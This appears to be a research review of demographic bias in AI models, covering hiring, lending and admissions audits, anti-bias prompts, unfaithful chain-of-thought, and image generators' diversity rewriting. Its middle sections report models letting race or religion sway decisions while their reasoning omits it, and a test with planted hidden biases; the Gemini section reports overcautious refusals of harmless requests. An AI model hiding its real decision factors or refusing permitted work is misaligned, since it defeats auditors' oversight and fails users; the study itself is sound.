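Many models already favour some groups, and an anti-bias instruction could weaken, preserve or strengthen that preference. Tamkin and colleagues' most effective instructions weakened Claude 2's preference for women and non-white people. When Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's guidelines on disparate treatment and disparate impact, the model still favoured women and minorities about as much as it had without the instruction. An and colleagues added a full job advert to their prompt, with and without an equal-opportunity statement, and again found similar results. Theirs is a weaker test because an equal-opportunity statement describes the employer's policy but gives no instructions for scoring candidates.

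Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found signs that an instruction can strengthen a preference. They gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 real résumés from 24 fields and asked, in separate prompts, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across the models, women were about 14 percent more likely than men with the same résumé to get a "yes" on hiring. Yet most models recommended lower pay for women, so the same model could favour women on hiring and men on pay.

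The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to uphold the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone in a fair and unbiased way. In five of the six models they tested with typically male and female names, this made the difference in hiring between men and women statistically clearer. For GPT-3.5, the p-value fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model treated men and women alike. It doesn't measure the size of the gap or show whom it favours. Under one of the study's added prompts, LLaMA 13B became up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

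The sentence contains two requests that can conflict. "Fair and unbiased" suggests that sex shouldn't matter, while "diversity" may suggest that the company wants more women. A model that then favours women might be overcorrecting, or it might be interpreting the sentence as an instruction to consider sex. An employer who wants equal treatment would do better to leave out "diversity", though the other studies don't show that a plainer instruction would work.

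Asking for reasons had a different side effect, making the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt. As in Christian and Mazor's experiments, a change to the prompt that was supposed to affect only bias also affected how strict the models were.

### Models that favour white or male candidates

Some hiring software uses a language model only to measure how well a résumé matches a job description, not to answer questions about the candidate. The model turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software picks the résumés whose embeddings are closest to the job description's.

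*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B. It used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, with a name placed at the top of each résumé. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1 percent of tests and female names in only 11.1 percent. In some comparisons, they favoured the other group over Black men in every test.

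The results depended heavily on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When they matched the names' frequency differently, the group that won most of the tests could change. Part of the apparent preference for white candidates may therefore be a preference for familiar names. Applicants with unfamiliar names would still lose out, but the remedy might be different.

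A chat model based on Mistral 7B also stood out in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white ones when adverts used the language of cultural fit. Yet the newer and larger Mistral Small strongly favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The company that made a model is therefore a poor guide to which group it will favour.

Reducing one bias can also make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods of reducing bias on ten models, targeting one kind of stereotype at a time: race, gender, religion or profession. One method was a prompt telling the model to avoid the targeted stereotype. The study then measured all four kinds, using a score that is higher when a model prefers sensible sentences to irrelevant ones and has no preference between stereotyped and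 anti-stereotyped sentences.

The methods significantly improved the targeted score in 20.6 percent of cases and worsened the scores for other kinds of stereotype in 31.5 percent. The score combines bias with ordinary language ability, so some of this harm was a loss of ability and not an increase in bias. Only three of the ten models were chat or instruction-tuned, which makes the study a poor test of how well prompts work. Still, it gives an employer who adds a sentence about sex to a prompt a reason to check for bias by race and age.

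### Does training cause the preference?

Researchers often suspect that developers' attempts to remove bias have gone too far. In the published version of the teaching study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues say the cause is unclear but suggest it may be training intended to correct bias. An and her co-authors likewise suggest in VoxDev that human feedback may have overcompensated for some biases. Every gender bias detected by *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) favoured women, and every racial bias favoured the minority group.

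The best evidence comes from comparing models before and after this training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found that instruction tuning strengthened the preferences for Black candidates and for women.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed the change through three stages of training. It prompted models to write stories about people in various jobs, without specifying gender, and recorded the gender of each character. The table shows how each stage changed the odds of a female character, with the base model's odds set to 1. The last column applies those odds to a job for which the base model would write a female character half the time.

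| Stage | Odds of a female character | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% |
| After imitating example answers | 2.31 | 70% |
| After learning which of two answers is preferred | 2.77 | 73% |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 3.14 | 76% |

Occupational stereotypes persisted through all three stages. The models chose women more often across occupations but still associated some jobs with women more than others. Training seems to have shifted the models' choices towards women in general without correcting the stereotypes.

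Other evidence fits the theory less well. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models associate with people from different groups. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order. If the base models already had this order, later training didn't create it.

Some of these results may also be better described as amplification than as overcorrection. The base models in the hiring study already gave women a slight advantage, and the tuned models gave them a larger one, so there was no disadvantage for women to correct. Ganguli and colleagues' model is a better example of overcorrection, because it favoured white students at first and Black students when instructed to ignore race.

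A theory of overgeneralised training must also explain why models did not favour some disadvantaged groups. The tuned models in the hiring study penalised disabled candidates more heavily than the base models did, and Claude 2 disfavoured people over 60. Perhaps developers' training examples cover race and sex more than disability and age. But a general habit of helping disadvantaged groups should have helped disabled and older people too, and it should not have put Black men at a disadvantage to white men in An and colleagues' tests.

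### Raters and names

Tamkin and colleagues also suspected that models pick up preferences from the people who rate their answers. In an experiment in *BA-DPO* (2026), researchers planted biases in the ratings used to train small models. When the training method was given no information about one of these biases, the model learned it. This suggests that raters could cause a model's preferences, but it doesn't show that they caused the ones in the hiring audits.

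The study of story characters gives some reason to doubt that ratings are the main cause. Most of the shift towards women came in the first stage, while the model was imitating example answers and before it learned from comparisons between answers. But the people or models that wrote the examples may have shared the raters' preferences, so the timing doesn't rule out human taste as a cause.

Differences between names are another possible explanation, but they can't account for everything. Names typical of Black and white people can differ in how common they are and what they suggest about a person's age or class, and Wilson and Caliskan's results show that such differences can change which group models favour. But in one version of their test, Gerszberg and colleagues paired the same gender-neutral name, such as Jordan or Riley, with "she/her" or "he/him", and the models still tended to favour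 women. Ganguli and colleagues stated each student's race outright, so unfamiliar names can't explain the reversal in their experiment.

Some of the advantage for women might also come from old stereotypes about women's work. Wang and Wu (2024) found in *JobFair* that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and that healthcare was the worst for men. If stereotypes were the whole explanation, women should lose their advantage in jobs that mostly men do. An and colleagues checked this by splitting their 20 jobs into two halves by the share of women working in them, and found that GPT-3.5 favoured women in both.

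### A test that could decide

*Biases in the Blind Spot* proposes comparing a base model with a further-trained version whose training data is otherwise identical. Existing comparisons fall short of this because instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions, follow a format and choose more decisively, as well as to avoid offensive answers. Any of these changes could explain an increase in the advantage for women.

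A developer could separate the possible causes of this preference by training the same base model in three ways. The first version would get the usual training. The second would get the same training without the examples about bias and discrimination. The third would keep those examples but use ratings from people with different political views. If the preference disappeared in the second version, the examples about bias would be the likely cause. If it changed in the third, the raters' views would matter. If it stayed the same in both, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the text used to train the base model or the general training to follow instructions.

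Each version would then need to judge the same applicants with and without an anti-bias instruction. Some prompts should state race and sex directly and others should use names, to show how much the results depend on the names. A baseline that omits names, race and sex should also be included, to show which group's chances have moved. *Fairness Is Not Enough* shows why the baseline matters, since one version of ChatGPT rated an underqualified applicant higher than the nameless résumé only when the name was typically Black. A Gemini model marked down an underqualified applicant with a Black, Hispanic or white name.

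### Bias or redress?

Researchers who agreed on the cause might still disagree about whether a preference for a disadvantaged group is a fault. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on whether their model should have treated Black and white students equally or favoured Black students, but they write that favouring Black students might be desirable where a decision is meant to correct for historical injustice and local law allows it. Gao and colleagues reject preferences in either direction, because a hiring tool that systematically favours one group fails to treat people equally. Kitahara and Yamaguchi say they use the term "prosocial overcorrection" only as a description, because researchers disagree about whether such treatment is a bias or a corrective. They add that favouring any group could cause an employer legal trouble.

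A model that favours Black applicants could be defended as redress for bias elsewhere in the job market. If human recruiters favour white names by 1.6 points, a model that favours Black names by one point may bring Black applicants' overall chances closer to equal. But the white applicant it rejects may never have benefited from a recruiter's bias, and the Black applicant it accepts may not be the one who lost out elsewhere. People who disagree about affirmative action will also disagree about how much this matters.

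The models' preferences would be an odd form of redress for disadvantaged groups in any case, because they vary with the wording of an advert and, in some studies, leave Black men, disabled people and older people worse off. The law professor had also asked for advice in which race played no part, so even a supporter of affirmative action could object that the model had made a choice that was the professor's to make.

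## Does a model's written reasoning show whether it used race or sex?

The law professor who wanted advice that ignored race and gender could check the model's reasoning for signs of either, but this check can mislead. A model can mention race without citing it as a reason, and race can influence a decision whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

Suppose a model begins its reasoning about the baker by copying out "41-year-old Black man who owns a bakery", then discusses only his credit score and profits. It has mentioned his race but hasn't cited it as a reason. His race may still have influenced the decision, and finding out whether it did takes a correspondence test.

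Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, describe a case where sex influenced a model's answers but its explanations never mentioned it. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Asked 100 times, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age.

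A model can also cite a reason that barely affected its answer. In a medical exam question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited her vital signs in every explanation and her mental state in none. But removing her mental state from the question shifted the model's answers far more than removing her vital signs did (0.32 versus 0.07 on the study's scale).

### Searching for factors the reasoning leaves out

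Matton and colleagues started with questions designed to bring out hidden bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, describes an automated search that doesn't require researchers to choose in advance which factors to test.

The search begins with 30 files that represent the whole set. OpenAI's o3 reads them and proposes factors that might sway a biased evaluator, such as the sex a name suggests or the formality of the writing. It doesn't see the tested model's answers. For each factor, o3 describes one edit that would strengthen it and one that would weaken or remove it.

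A second model applies these edits to make two versions of each file, and a third checks whether the versions differ in anything else that could affect the decision. This check removed 235 of 556 factors. One of these was the prestige of a candidate's school, because the edits often replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a lower degree from a community college.

The search also drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30 percent of its answers to the unedited files. It then runs the remaining pairs and looks at the decisions that flip. Suppose the model judges 1,000 pairs of files that differ only in sex. It accepts only the woman in 70 pairs and only the man in 30, and treats both alike in the rest. Women therefore have an advantage of four percentage points. If sex made no difference, flips should go each way about equally often, and McNemar's test measures how far they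 depart from that:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-30)^2}{70+30} = 16$$

Here b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Chance alone would produce a value this high about six times in 100,000. The search tests many factors at once, so it uses a strict threshold for evidence. With 50 factors, for instance, the probability would have to be below one in 1,000.

Finally, another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions, and the search drops any factor cited in more than 30 percent of it. The remaining factors are "unverbalized biases", which change decisions but rarely appear among the stated reasons.

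Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models and three tasks: 1,336 hiring files from Karvonen and Marks's data, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The effects they found ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The uniform preference for women and minority groups mentioned earlier is based on the 22 sex biases and 21 race or ethnicity biases they counted in the six models other than xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

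The 43 biases are not independent findings, because the search often tested the same attribute in several ways, for example by changing pronouns, changing first names or writing "male Director" in a job title. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for four of the sex biases in hiring alone. The 22 sex biases come from 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and the 21 race or ethnicity biases from 10. The agreement in direction is still striking, but the count covers only biases that the models didn't openly cite.

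Some much larger influences appeared in the reasoning. One model accepted candidates who lived near the job 20 percentage points more often than those in a distant country, and its reasoning mentioned location in every flipped decision. Good English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, and the reasoning mentioned it 79 percent of the time. In lending, good English gave applicants a smaller advantage, and three models' reasoning rarely mentioned it. The reasoning can therefore reveal much about what drives a model's decisions, but what it leaves out varies by task.

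### Two arguments from one debt ratio

In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 read two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both gave the same debt-to-income ratio, which compares a person's debt payments with their income. Claude didn't cite religion in either response. In one, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern and rejected the application. In the other, it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio and approved the loan.

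Either response would look like an ordinary lending judgement if an auditor read it alone, since lenders do worry about debt and make allowances for applicants with good credit. The problem appears only when the auditor compares the two.

Even then, a single pair is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the models with some randomness and Claude might have given two different answers to the same application. The full set of 2,500 applications is better evidence. Across it, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses in which the decision flipped.

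In another pair, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564 and wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

The suspicion about his income is reasonable, but Claude raised it only for the white applicant. As with the outdated résumé format in Karvonen and Marks's study, the stated reason could be a good one that the model applied unevenly. Across 1,490 pairs, Claude approved minority applicants six percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

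### Grok's open discussion of race

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly than the other models. When it judged unedited university applications, 67.5 percent of its responses mentioned whether the applicant seemed to belong to a racial minority, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

In admissions, Grok often counted minority status as a plus. It described one applicant as a "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and wrote that this "adds diversity value". The prompt gave it the role of an admissions officer at a highly selective university but did not mention diversity. In lending, Grok sometimes mentioned demographics but dismissed them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

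The search found only three uncited biases in Grok, two about race in hiring and one about sex in lending. It found none in admissions. The count seems to be low partly because fewer factors influenced Grok's decisions. Of 30 factors that at least one other model had used without citing, Arcuschin and colleagues found that 17 had no significant effect on Grok. But another ten were excluded because Grok had mentioned them.

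Arcuschin and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that the same racial bias operates in Grok and GPT-4.1 but is mentioned only in Grok's reasoning. Grok's reasoning mentioned minority status so often that the search dropped that factor before measuring its effect. GPT-4.1 favoured applicants from perceived minorities by 2.6 points, and Grok might favour them by more, by less or not at all. Grok's comments about diversity suggest that it does favour them, but Claude's comments about vital signs suggested an influence that turned out to be very small.

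How much a model's reasoning reveals can also depend on the subject. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models sometimes misrepresented a source document. Claude's reasoning usually contained an explicit argument that the source was misinformation, while GPT-4o's typically covered the document's structure without mentioning whether it was misinformation. So even if a Claude model's reasoning rarely mentions race in a loan decision, it may openly mention other influences.

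### When a disclaimer looks worse than silence

Suppose the bank compares three models on the baker's application and runs each one many times with his race changed.

| Model | What it writes about race | Approval if Black | Approval if white |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I must not let race matter" | 60% | 60% |
| B | Nothing | 54% | 62% |
| C | "I must not let race matter" | 54% | 62% |

Model A treats the two applicants alike, but a compliance officer who searches the reasoning for racial terms will flag model A and clear model B. An instruction not to discriminate could make this mistake more common by prompting models to write sentences like model A's. The bank may also worry about how such a sentence would look in court.

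Arcuschin and colleagues' method can make the opposite mistake. Their formal definition counts dismissing a factor as citing it, so the search could drop model C because it counts as open about race, even though race changed its decisions. They acknowledge the problem in discussing Grok, whose remarks about irrelevant demographics led the search to drop factors that Grok hadn't used as justification.

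A grader can be told to make the distinction. The prompt in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) tells a model that scores reasoning for bias not to treat "the mere mention of a demographic group" as evidence of bias. This should protect model A, but it won't catch model B, because the grader judges only the written reasoning.

Organisations have some incentive to prefer models that don't mention race or sex in their reasoning. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people judged a hiring decision more unfair when the explanation for it was discriminatory than when there was no explanation. That is a sensible reaction to an admission of bias, and the experiment didn't test disclaimers like model A's. But the result suggests that a company whose model openly discusses race or sex could face more criticism than one whose model uses them without saying so.

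A developer could respond by penalising every mention of race during training. This might turn model C into model B, hiding the influence of race while leaving it in place. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers generally avoid training written reasoning to "look nice". It treats the ability to monitor reasoning as easy to lose.

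A model's written reasoning can also omit its efforts to avoid bias. Matton and colleagues asked three models which of two men helping with a bake sale was generally incompetent. One man was rich, and the other, who had a low income, had asked for help with the measurements. All three models almost always chose "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous.

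The mention of wealth had apparently made the models more cautious, perhaps because of safety training, and their explanations left this out. In the same way, a model that adjusts its answer because the baker is Black might attribute the result to his credit score. Matton and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged models to avoid stereotypes. It did not make the explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so. Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions, so this is limited evidence about anti-bias instructions in general.

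### What does an omission prove?

It is often hard to tell whether reasoning cites a factor as a reason or only mentions it. Arcuschin and colleagues had two people label 100 responses, and their detector model's output matched the resulting labels 84 percent of the time. Its mistakes tended to be false alarms, such as treating any reference to a candidate's education as a stated preference for educated candidates. False alarms cause the search for hidden biases to drop factors, so it probably misses some biases.

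They tested the search by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain loan applicants and hide the reason. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases and missed the other six because the detector marked them as cited in the reasoning. The method also can't detect when a model cites a proxy, such as an activity associated with one group, instead of the group itself. The edited files may also contain differences that the quality check missed.

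In much of the other research on written reasoning, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and check whether a model that switches to A acknowledges the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

Such figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4 percent. Adding a panel of language models to review the remaining cases raised this to 82.6 percent. A stricter judge, which counted a case only if the model had treated the hint as a reason, found 69.7 percent. For hints that appealed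 to someone's opinion, the rate was 97.3 percent with the panel method and 53.9 percent with the strict judge. One model ranked first out of 12 under one of these two methods and seventh under the other, so a ranking of models by how often they acknowledge using race could be equally unstable.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out without being false, since a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model. If a model omits a hint for lack of space, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. The chance that a small Gemma model would acknowledge the professor's hint at least once rose to nearly 90 percent over 16 attempts. But extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata. A loan officer who reads only one response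 about the baker also wouldn't see an acknowledgement that would have appeared in another.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect an answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. In the same way, the applicant's religion may have changed how Claude argued about the debt ratio, and that argument may have led to the decision. The reasoning would then be part of how Claude decided, but an auditor couldn't learn from it that religion mattered.

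Training a model to reason at length doesn't clearly solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, with an ordinary model built on the same base. They found that each model, when assessing loans, showed three biases that its written reasoning didn't mention. Earlier research had found that reasoning models acknowledged planted hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for ordinary models. The influence of a name may be harder to put into words than a hint such as a professor's opinion, which is a separate sentence that a model can easily point to.

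Human reviewers may not make up for what the reasoning omits. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations of a model's predictions helped people recognise that the model was unfair. Yet the decisions they made with its help became less balanced between men and women, possibly because the explanations helped them rationalise its predictions.

Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable substitute either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of other models' responses and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the other models' internal activity did not improve Claude's predictions. The tools often detected both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one had caused the other. The study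 mostly covered everyday chatbot behaviours, not decisions about race. But as they point out, anyone with access to the model can make the edit and run it again. The baker can do this with a correspondence test, repeated often enough to distinguish a real difference from random variation.

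## When is it right to take group membership into account?

In a correspondence test on the baker's loan, any consistent difference between the Black and white versions counts as a fault. The same test would be misleading for questions about who must register for the US military draft, because the law requires men to register but not women. A model that gave the same answer for both sexes would pass the test, even though its answer would be wrong for one of them.

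Wang, Phan and colleagues call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), they reviewed 37 sets of questions that test language models for bias and found that 32 rested on the assumption that groups should be treated alike. Even Tamkin and colleagues' cases included a decision about whether to go on a date, where most people care about the other person's age and sex.

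Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions from normative ones. A descriptive question, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation, has a factual answer. A normative question, such as who should get a loan, is about what ought to happen, and its answer depends on values. A developer can improve a model's descriptive answers by having it look up the facts, but must decide which values the model should apply before improving its normative answers.

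### Testing for difference awareness

The team wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, US law and asylum. The other four are normative and cover harmful assumptions, offensive remarks, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In half of each set, the right answer picks out one group. In the other half, the right answer is that the groups are the same. Two scores summarise the results:

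$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

For questions where the groups differ, A is the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong group, and C the number that indicate no difference. For questions where the groups are the same, D and E count the answers that pick one group or the other. The first score is low if a model misses real differences, and the second is low if it also draws distinctions where there are none.

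Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where one group is the right answer. It picks the right group 600 times, picks the wrong one 100 times, and answers that there is no difference 300 times. On another 1,000 questions, where "no difference" is the right answer, it wrongly picks a group 200 times. It scores 0.60 on the first measure and 600/800, or 0.75, on the second. If an anti-bias instruction makes it pick groups less often, so that it is right only 300 times on the first set and wrongly picks a group only 60 times on the second, its second score rises to 300/360, or 0.83. But its first score falls to 0.30, slightly worse than guessing among the three options.

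Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored almost perfectly on two older fairness tests, including Tamkin's, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. Models with more general knowledge did better on the second measure but not on the first.

The team then gave three of the larger models four anti-bias instructions from earlier research. The instructions lowered the first score in nearly every case. They affected the normative questions more, but also caused factual mistakes. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Asylum was the exception, perhaps because the instructions made the models more willing to grant that one of the groups had a valid claim.

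The same thing happened in ordinary chat. In January 2025, the researchers asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. It suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, who is white and British.

Some of the decline was just instruction-following. One of the four instructions was Tamkin and colleagues' "Ignore demographics" prompt, which states that using protected characteristics is illegal. A model that then refuses to say which sex is overrepresented in a job is arguably following that prompt. But another instruction asked only for an answer "as unbiased and objective as possible", which should not change the answer to a factual question about the workforce.

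The lower normative scores are less clearly a loss. One question is whether more effort should go into recruiting Black or white Americans as management analysts, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would consider a switch to "neither" an improvement. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind some of their questions, and advise against averaging scores across the eight sets.

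They also tried the opposite approach with three group-conscious instructions. One told the models that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. The models then recognised more differences on the normative questions, but they also drew more unwarranted distinctions. None of the instructions they tried taught the models when group membership matters. An organisation that adds an anti-bias sentence to a general assistant's standing instructions should therefore expect it to affect answers to factual questions about groups as well as decisions about applicants.

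### A baseball cap, a hijab and a kidney formula

In one of the legal questions, a clothing store forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads, and the model has to decide which the store may refuse to allow, a baseball cap or a hijab. The store may refuse the cap but generally has to make an exception for the hijab, because US employment law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. To answer correctly, the model has to consider the wearer's religion rather than treat the two alike.

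The medical questions can be harder, because a real difference between racial groups doesn't settle whether a doctor should use race. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A formula widely used from 2009 combined the creatinine level with the patient's age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its designers had found that Black participants in their studies had more creatinine in their blood than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well.

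The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function is 20 or below. If a patient's other details gave an estimate of 18, the multiplier raised it to 20.9 for a Black patient, who then did not qualify.

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. Race is a social category that groups people of very different ancestry, so it is a poor substitute for whatever biological factors affect creatinine. The task force was also concerned that the old formula's race multiplier could delay treatment for Black patients, who already have higher rates of kidney failure.

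The new formula drops race but keeps sex, and its errors still differ between Black patients and others. Inker and colleagues, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, compared estimates from both formulas with direct measurements. The old formula's estimates were typically about four units too high for Black patients and less than one unit too high for others. The new formula's estimates were typically about four units too low for Black patients and about four units too high for others. The errors now tend to bring Black patients into treatment earlier instead of later, which the profession judged to be better.

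In other cases, including race can help the disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of bowel cancer prediction by Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson. Family history was less predictive for Black patients, partly because their records were worse, so a formula that treated it the same way for everyone could miss Black patients at high risk. Including race let the formula adjust for this difference. A model that had learned from the kidney case that race doesn't belong in medicine would get the cancer case wrong.

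### Pictures of people who don't exist

A bank can remove race from a loan file, but an image generator given only the word "firefighter" must still produce a face, which viewers will usually see as having some race and sex. The firefighter doesn't exist, so there is no correct race or sex to look up. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues note in *Stable Bias* that this complicates any audit, because the usual definitions of diversity refer to social categories of living people.

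If nobody intervenes, the generator's training data determines what it produces. Cleaning that data can distort it further. OpenAI found that filtering the training images for DALL-E 2 created or amplified biases towards some groups. The company later explained that its filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

OpenAI added a correction to DALL-E 2 for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* dates the change to July 18, 2022. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

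OpenAI acknowledged in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that the next version, DALL-E 3, still tended to draw people who looked white, young and female. By then, ChatGPT was rewriting users' short requests as longer ones before passing them to the image generator. OpenAI tuned this rewriting to describe a wider range of people. Users who persuaded ChatGPT to reveal its instructions found that it had to state the descent and gender of each person in a picture. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a request for "a group of pedestrians" that becomes "a diverse group of pedestrians".

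This is a group-conscious instruction that the user usually hasn't written and may not know about. OpenAI meant it to apply only when a request left the person's appearance open. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI also tried having a second model revise the rewritten prompts. The best version of this scored 77.1 on an internal test of how well the prompts followed the company's guidelines, compared with 64.0 for the simpler system and 60.8 with no tuning. OpenAI launched the simpler system, partly because it was faster.

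A diversity instruction that doesn't recognise exceptions can produce historically inaccurate images, as happened with Google's Gemini. In February 2024, about three weeks after the Gemini app began generating images of people, users were sharing its images of racially diverse Nazis and non-white American Founding Fathers. Google paused the feature. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

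Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should have followed prompts such as "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" exactly.

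One mistake was to vary race where historical facts determined it, and the other was to treat a request as suspect because it mentioned race. Both come from failing to tell when race matters, which Wang and colleagues' questions also test for.

### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Researchers couldn't test Gemini while the feature was off, but Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment on DALL-E 3 and an open model, Stable Diffusion, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They used GPT-4o to list groups that took part in historical events, and Wikipedia to identify which races those groups included. Two volunteers checked a sample and judged 92.5 percent of the race labels correct.

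The generators then had to draw the participants in 600 cases, with and without a request for diversity. Software found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial groups. The main score is the share of the seven groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it gets five of the seven right, or 71 percent. The table shows the results for DALL-E 3, with the last column converted from the study's percentages.

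| Added to the request | Groups correctly included or left out | Surplus of racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can have this role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both diversity requests made DALL-E 3's pictures less accurate, and Stable Diffusion's too, though by less. DALL-E 3 already showed too many groups without the requests. Its own prompt rewriting may have contributed, and so may the software that estimated race from the generated faces. Those estimates make the absolute scores unreliable, but the same software scored every version, so the drop of about eight points is probably real.

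Wan and colleagues also asked a language model to think step by step before writing the final image request. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on race, but the model could still correctly state that only men took part in an event and then plan how to add women because the original request had asked for diversity.

Having a language model look up who was there worked better. It read the relevant Wikipedia passages and added the facts about race to the request, and the pictures became more accurate than those made with no diversity request at all. The remedy was to give the image generator more information about race, because an instruction to ignore race would have left its defaults in place.

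### The order on "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures became the leading example in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Without naming Gemini, the order describes a major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google had described the aim as sensible but missing exceptions, whereas the order objects to the aim itself and lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI.

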